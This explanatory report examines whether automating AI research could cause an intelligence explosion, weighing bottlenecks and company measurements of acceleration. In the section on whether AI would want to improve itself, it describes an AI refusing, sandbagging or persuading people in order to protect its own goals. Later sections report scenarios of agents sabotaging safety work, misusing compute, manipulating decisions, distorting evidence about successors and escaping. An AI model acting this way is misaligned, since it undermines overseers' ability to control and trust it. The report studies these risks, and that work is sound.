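Even if a company had plenty of chips, other limits might slow its automated researchers. People might need time to check and approve the work. The models might choose poor problems, misjudge results, or run out of useful training data.

If such limits only delay full automation, companies will reach their thresholds later, but the thresholds will matter just as much. If the limits persist after full automation, a company could cross its threshold and see little change in the pace of progress.

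### Human steps and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster. Those 90 days become 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining work would still take 10 days, so the project could never be more than 10 times faster.

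In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Slow human steps would therefore hinder reaching some thresholds more than others. Suppose a tenth of the work stays at its old pace and software progress speeds up as much as the projects do. AI would then have to do the rest of the work about four times faster to triple the pace of software progress, which is roughly what Anthropic's acceleration route requires. It would have to do that work 81 times faster to reach the ninefold speed-up that OpenAI's lagging indicator would probably require.

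Anthropic ran into this problem when human code review became a bottleneck. An automated reviewer built on its model Claude now reads every proposed change to the company's code. In Anthropic's test on old changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful extra check. But it would have missed the other two thirds, so the test doesn't show that Anthropic could safely drop human review. The company has a similar problem outside engineering, where staff now come up with far more projects and tools than they have time to pursue.

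Once a company fully automates its research, AI can by definition do the reviewing, approving and coordinating too. The company could still choose to keep people in charge of some steps, as OpenAI plans to. But this would slow research only while the company kept doing so, and a company worried about its rivals might stop.

Full automation doesn't remove the time spent waiting for experiments. If a 100-day project includes 30 days of waiting for training runs, and AI does everything else instantly, the project is only 3.3 times faster. More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, but that doesn't help when researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. To speed up the project further, they would have to make each run shorter or learn more from it.

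### Research judgement

Choosing problems and deciding which results to trust may be the hardest parts of research to automate. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks this is one reason that progress won't take off. In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2025, he contrasts AI research with the board game Go, where the rules determine who has won. AI researchers explore the data, develop intuitions and sometimes risk a big training run on a hunch. While working on a set of models called Tülu 3, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small dataset for teaching models to follow instructions also made them better at maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that anyone would have made it by trying to raise a score.

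Lambert developed the argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. AI agents can already improve a single measure, such as a model's error rate on test data, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert says more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He expects that, in hindsight, progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

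In reply to Lambert's 2025 post, a reader who thinks an explosion is likely argued that fully automated researchers would, by definition, be able to do the messy work too. That's a good reply to much of Lambert's case. If hunches are hard to automate, models will take longer to reach the automation thresholds, but we can infer little from this about how fast progress would be afterwards.

Lambert also argues that ten thousand copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, so each extra copy adds less. This argument would still apply after full automation. In the growth model described earlier, this would lower λ, the exponent for duplicated work. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would turn the growth model's accelerating example into its slowing one. A company could reduce the duplication by training several different models, but it would have to spend compute on each one.

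In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark accept that people are still better than Claude at choosing research problems, but they expect AI to keep speeding up research even if Claude never learns to do this well. Part of their reasoning is that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that.

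Amdahl's law suggests that this acceleration would reach a limit. If directing the research is 5% of the work and people always have to do it, research can never go more than 20 times faster. That would be far more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's acceleration threshold requires, but AI would have to take over more and more of the judgement involved in directing research for progress to keep accelerating. Early tests suggest that models are getting better at this kind of judgement.

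### Data from people and data from machines

Some of what looks like progress in algorithms may be progress in data. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If software improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Better data could explain part of the gap. Companies now choose their training data much more carefully, and they train models on the output of stronger ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute.

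Such gains might not continue in an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that companies can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. For example, a company can pay former bankers to build financial models, or have an AI rebuild a complicated program that people wrote. To get past the ceiling, AI has to produce better examples than any it has learned from. If that is harder than reaching the ceiling, estimates of *r* based on past progress are too high.

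AI can already make its own training data where answers are easy to check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can write many maths problems, keep the ones whose answers prove correct, and use them to train the next model. For skills that are harder to check, companies need people to build realistic training environments. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for leading AI developers, says that expertise is the bottleneck. To train models to resist attacks, for instance, he needs expert attackers, and only a limited number are available to hire.

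Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Models work well with the transformer because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and models might be worse than people at working with the new design. AI could write the missing material, but models often learn less well from AI-written material than from human writing.

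Forethought still concludes that data limits would only slow an explosion, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. It reasons that data problems would lengthen each step by about the same factor. If three successive improvements would otherwise take 4, 3 and 2.25 months, and data problems made each take 50% longer, they would take 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months, and progress would still accelerate. This depends on the factor staying constant. If it started at 1.5 and grew by half with each step, the same improvements would take 6, 6.75 and 7.6 months, and progress would slow.

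Forethought is less confident about the period before full automation, and accepts that a lack of data might delay it significantly. AI systems have plenty of computer code to learn from, but far fewer records of good research judgement.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), a former GovAI researcher, makes a stronger case for the importance of human data. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would score ever higher on its own tests without becoming much better at most things in the outside world. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test.

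Reed thinks models get good at what they can practise. For most jobs, the internet has plenty of commentary but few step-by-step records of anyone doing the work. He compares training on this material to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. More efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. He doubts that simulations could supply the missing data, partly because some of it, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until people make their choices.

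Forethought answers that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Automated researchers could therefore develop a method that learns from few examples and test it on many kinds of computer task before applying it to other work. Reed anticipated this reply and doubts that researchers could tell which methods work best without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

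Reed concludes that policymakers may be wrong to focus on automated AI research. If he is right, a company could automate its research and still need years of outside experience before its models became dangerous in some other fields. But his argument is weakest for the abilities closest to AI research. He treats coding as an exception, because a program's text is the work itself and not a description of it. Hacking is similar, so automated research could still quickly make models much better at it.

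He is also arguing mainly about time. Transformer found that both sides expect AI to transform the world eventually. One side thinks this could begin within months of AI improving itself, while the other thinks it might take five years, twenty years or longer.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

AI has made important discoveries in mathematics since Lambert's 2025 Interconnects post, which repeated the common question of why AI had made no discoveries despite having so much human knowledge to draw on. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists several from 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. OpenAI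 then announced results on ten more long-standing problems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of AI output at its prices for a public model.

So AI can do original research, at least where answers are easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture says that polynomial functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. To check a counterexample, a computer only has to calculate one determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. A model can try a huge number of ideas when the bad ones are this easy to discard.

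Checking an idea in AI research often means training a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed all the experiments. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, roughly 90 times as much per result as OpenAI's mathematics.

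The agents' result then did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A correct proof can't fail this way, because it holds for every case it covers.

Mathematicians had also done much of the work of choosing the problems. Many of the questions AI has worked on come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of Erdős's statements were ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. If proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove will matter more. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that AI users are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that they could become scarce.

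The successes in mathematics are therefore good evidence that AI could do the parts of AI research that have quick and reliable tests, such as making training code run faster, but weaker evidence that it could decide which of a hundred promising methods to test for a month on a company's largest cluster.

### Whether progress has to slow down

Thorstad's argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* doesn't depend on any one bottleneck. He calls an intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim and points out that fast growth often levels off. His example is a 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026.

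His main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they produced less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by adding far more people and money.

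The chip example supports his case less than it seems to, because ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about four doublings, so *r* for chips was around 5. If each doubling in capacity had also doubled the research effort, as it might with automated researchers, progress would have accelerated. This simple method gave a figure about three times too high for computer chess, but even a third of 5 is well above 1.

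Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether intelligence has grown slowly or quickly therefore depends partly on how one measures it.

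His claim that growth would eventually slow is more convincing, because other feedback loops do. Good teachers train better teachers, and companies invest their profits in research that brings more profit, but neither process keeps accelerating, because each round adds less than the one before. AI might level off soon after reaching human ability, as human data became less useful and the easy improvements ran out. It will probably also match people at some research tasks years before others, which would spread out any acceleration. An explosion therefore isn't inevitable, but progress could still level off either just above human ability or far beyond it.

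A gain smaller than an intelligence explosion would be enough to meet the thresholds. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Anthropic's acceleration route requires the pace of progress to double, which could happen even if he is right about diminishing returns in the long run.

### Whether AI would want to improve itself

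The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. He argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI capable of improving itself would often have good reason not to, because a more capable successor could threaten it just as advanced AI could threaten people.

Salib imagines an AI whose training rewards it for making paper clips. It bends metal to make them and comes to value bending metal for its own sake. If it trained a better successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The two would then compete for the same metal, and the successor would probably win. The first AI would do better not to build a successor unless it knew how to give it the same goals.

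The outcome therefore depends on which abilities AI develops first. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, self-improvement is harder, and controlling a successor's goals is hardest. If so, AI would recognise the danger before it could improve itself, and would hold off until it could do so safely. He predicts that progress will pause near human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

AIs that don't want their successors built may be unable to prevent it, since companies decide whether to train the next model. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, including code for developing its successors. To stop this work, an AI would have to refuse to do it, do it badly on purpose or persuade people to stop. Some AIs might also have no strong goals of their own to protect, in which case Salib's argument wouldn't apply to them.

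If models did hold back research to protect their own goals, an intelligence explosion would be less likely, but developers would already have a serious problem because the models would be working against them, possibly in secret. Salib himself warns that AI could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or nuclear war without ever improving itself.

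## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The claim that AI has made AI research twice as fast could mean that a task takes half as long, that each researcher gets twice as much done, or that AI is improving at twice its old pace. Only the pace of improvement counts toward the acceleration thresholds. Most figures that companies publish measure task time or researcher output, and a large gain in either can lead to only a small gain in the pace of improvement.

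Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code, and AI lets her write it twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, she gets about a third more done. What this adds to progress depends partly on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

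If every researcher produces a third more with the same research compute, software progress speeds up by 17%. If software supplies half of all AI progress, as in Anthropic's example, AI progress as a whole speeds up by only 9%. The same calculation for larger gains gives:

| Output per researcher | Pace of software progress | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times | 1.17 times | 1.09 times |
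| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 54 times | 9 times | 5 times |

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If labour replaces compute less easily than that, the gains in progress are smaller.

### Trials with programmers

The best-controlled evidence on how AI affects task times comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers (summary reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, although the developers believed that AI was speeding them up. The tools are long out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

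METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR called the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and started to redesign the study.

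Even an accurate measure of speed can exaggerate how much AI helps. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. METR therefore asked people how much more value they were creating with AI.

Something similar happens with software in general. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites work by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of software releases.

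### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's June 2026 essay gave the most detailed figures any developer had yet published about its own staff. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

By the table above, an eightfold increase in output might have doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, but Anthropic says its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code also did work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but without Claude, Anthropic would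 probably have kept putting it off.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work backwards from the eightfold figure to researchers' productivity, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The figure is hard to explain by faster coding alone. If coding was half of an engineer's job, and each piece of code still needed as much planning and review, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. So AI must have sped up the other work too, or engineers must be doing less of it for each line. One commenter on Kwa's post raised a less favorable possibility, saying that their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

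Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about such estimates. Even a fourfold gain would make AI progress only about 1.6 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, unless research compute also grew faster.

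Other tests measured what Claude could do by itself. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the code was at the start. The test also has a fixed goal and a clear score, which much of AI research lacks.

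An Anthropic study of research judgement is more relevant to full automation. The researchers picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a colleague and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each of these moments, the human had taken a detour. The researchers showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the human's. It preferred Opus 4.5's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

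These were moments when the human had chosen badly, so a model could win many of them without having better judgement overall. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If weak and strong moments were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first and 20% of the second would win about 42% overall. That would still be impressive, but the figure would be lower if researchers make fewer weak choices than strong ones, as they probably do. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence that models are progressing than either score is that they match people.

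### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI's comparison is based on how long the agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

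OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It notes that its compute had grown a lot over the same period, so the increase isn't all due to agents. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

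OpenAI's November update reported how often agents finish tasks with no help at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. By then, according to OpenAI, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 worth a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

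The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish alone doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but the gain in researchers' speed was smaller. If the tasks agents finished alone took researchers no time, and every other task took as long as it did before AI, researchers would have got through two-to-four-hour tasks 1.3 times as fast in March and 1.9 times as fast in October as they did before AI. The real gain could be larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone. It could also be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results.

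Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside companies with the length implied by benchmark trends. The benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and he says the gap has been growing. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so forecasts that treat the two as equivalent probably expect full automation too soon. But a company could be speeding up its research long before its agents can handle long projects reliably.

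### The pace of AI progress

Capability trends come closer to what the acceleration thresholds measure. METR's best-known trend tracks the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. By June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. Claude Opus 3 could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks two years later.

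The best models have since become too capable for many of the tests to measure. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A faster trend doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the time horizon. The cause was apparently reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People invented these models when AI agents were of little use in research.

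The most direct evidence on the thresholds is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

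Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

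Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions, and it noted that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

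But experiments also use compute. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling both labour and research compute makes software progress three times as fast, while tripling labour alone makes it 1.8 times as fast and tripling compute alone makes it 1.6 times as fast. After allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%.

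The share to credit to AI depends on the question. Anthropic might not have wanted the extra chips if AI hadn't given its researchers more ideas to test, so some of the progress from those chips may be due to AI. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without extra chips, so Tadepalli's way of counting is better for that question. The dispute may not matter much for Anthropic's threshold, because automation only has to account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a little under half could qualify.

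nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too. If the whole field had first gained a doubling from reasoning and then another from coding agents, the leading models should be improving four times as fast as before. Instead, each company seems to have had one doubling. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later.

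This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Both accounts could be partly right. The boost from reasoning training may have faded while help from AI grew, which would have kept the overall pace steady.

A bigger model might also explain part of the rise. Judging by public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, and METR also rejects it. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits the data quite well, which would still be an acceleration but less than a doubling.

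### What developers have concluded about their own models

Anthropic became less certain of its judgements during 2026, and by February it was already finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its entry-level threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

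In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

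Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic had met the numerical part of its threshold was largely a matter of judgement.

On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It also said the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. Later system cards gave higher estimates of the overall acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more and a card for a Haiku model at about 1.7.

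In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met but still held that its new model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to that judgement about the model, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had also concluded from that estimate and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

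OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is closer to the research assistant in OpenAI's High threshold than to the superhuman research scientist in its Critical one. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up a system. The Critical threshold can also be reached if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, but OpenAI's figures on code and experiments can't show whether that has happened.

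### One jump or continuing acceleration

The measurements are evidence against the argument that automation could hardly speed up AI progress. AI probably accounts for much of Anthropic's acceleration, even though people still direct the research and agents fail at many tasks. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

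They are much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. One doubling of the pace could be a single jump, and nostalgebraist sees roughly steady progress at Anthropic both before and after the change in late 2025. The rise in published estimates from 1.5 to 1.9 within a few weeks isn't conclusive, because part of it came from adding the scores of unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each gain in capability would have to help research considerably more than it does now for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

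The acceleration also happened while companies were adding chips quickly. If Anthropic's overall pace is 1.9 times what it was, and software supplies half of progress, software must be improving 2.8 times as fast as before. If research labour and research compute contributed to this speedup in the proportions of Greenblatt's formula, then with no extra research chips, software would have improved about 1.8 times as fast as before, and AI progress overall would have been about 1.4 times as fast.

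Another year of data would help show whether the pace of progress jumped once, in late 2025, or is still rising because AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's models have been gaining about 29 points a year on the company's index, compared with roughly 15 before. The yearly gain should stay near 29 points if there was a single jump, but should keep rising, even after allowing for new chips, if AI is increasingly accelerating its own development.

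## Dangers of automated AI research that need no explosion

Many people who fear automated AI research doubt that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed some scepticism about explosive growth because of technical limits, so at least 11 did both. The sample wasn't random (182 people received an invitation), so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

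The critics' argument does not allow for this combination of views. It depends on the assumptions that automation is dangerous only because it speeds up AI progress, and that only an explosion would make progress dangerously fast.

### A workshop on the minimum safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking discussed these dangers. The participants broadly agreed on how the harm might come about and distinguished the risks of automation itself from the risks of rapid improvement. Researchers at Chinese institutions, including Fudan University and Shanghai AI Lab, co-wrote the paper.

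If a company hands most of its research to AI agents, its staff may understand less of it and miss accidents, misuse or bad aims. The agents might sabotage safety work or use the company's chips for unapproved projects. Rapid improvement brings different problems, since governments and safety teams may fall behind and a stolen or escaped model could keep improving.

The workshop produced a threshold for each kind of risk, with two recommendations attached to each:

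| Threshold | When a company reaches it | What it should do by then |
|---|---|---|
| One: automation | Giving up AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half its researchers and engineers | Understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its AI systems; be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its compute |
| Two: rapid improvement | AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help | Promptly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic new risks; stop people and AI systems from stealing its critical software |

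Clymer and colleagues write that Threshold Two "may never be crossed" if fast, cheap improvements from software alone don't appear. They attach no such condition to Threshold One. The participants therefore thought that automation called for safeguards even if it never led to rapid improvement.

Threshold Two doesn't strictly require an explosion either. In its definition, "quickly" means within about a year, and "catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. One large jump in the pace of research might be enough to reach that level in a year. The definition also doesn't assume a fixed stock of chips, because "little compute" allows up to 100 times what leading developers use for training.

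Survey estimates, though unreliable, suggest that Anthropic crossed Threshold One in the spring of 2026, before it thought AI had doubled its pace of progress. If a company's output is proportional to its staff, it reaches this threshold once AI more than doubles what each person produces. In February 2026 Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, and their median estimate was that it doubled their output, which is right at the threshold. In a larger survey about Mythos Preview a month later, the median was a fourfold gain. At that level, the company would lose three quarters of its output if it gave up AI.

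The workshop's thresholds bind nobody. Clymer and colleagues call them communication tools, meant to help researchers and policymakers agree on goals.

### Progress that outruns defences

Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. How far behind people fall will probably depend on the field. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can speed up both cyberattacks and the defences against them, since both are largely digital. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time.

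Faster AI research can cause a dangerous capability to arrive before the defence against it, even if the pace doesn't keep rising. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the capability would appear in 18 months at today's pace, and that the defence takes six months to design and six to manufacture. The defence would be ready six months early. If AI doubles the speed of both AI progress and the design work, but manufacturing still takes six months, the capability and the defence both arrive after nine months. If AI progress and design become five times as fast, the capability arrives after less than four months and the defence after more than seven.

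Developers already feel some of this pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives three reasons why the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment had become more urgent: rapid progress in its internal research, a security incident, and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

This danger depends on speed, but even a modest acceleration could be enough to cause harm where defenders have little time to spare, though it might do none elsewhere. Chan and colleagues add that AI could also speed up safety research, and that it might become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before the rest, which would give society more time to respond.

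### AI systems that help build their successors

In a February 2026 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic considers AI models that powerful organisations use heavily, for example to write much of their critical code. Such models might use their access to manipulate decisions or exploit security weaknesses. They could do harm without a lasting plan, by pursuing dangerous goals only in some situations or by making innocent mistakes when the stakes were high. Models that do AI research could also influence the training of their successors and distort the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

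This can happen only if models have extensive access and at least sometimes behave badly, and people fail to notice. Automation gives models more access and leaves fewer people watching. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

These dangers don't require faster progress. If each generation of models had a 5% chance of passing an undetected flaw to the next, the chance of it happening at least once in ten generations would be about 40%, whether they took two years or ten years. A slower pace would still help, because people would have more time to improve their checks.

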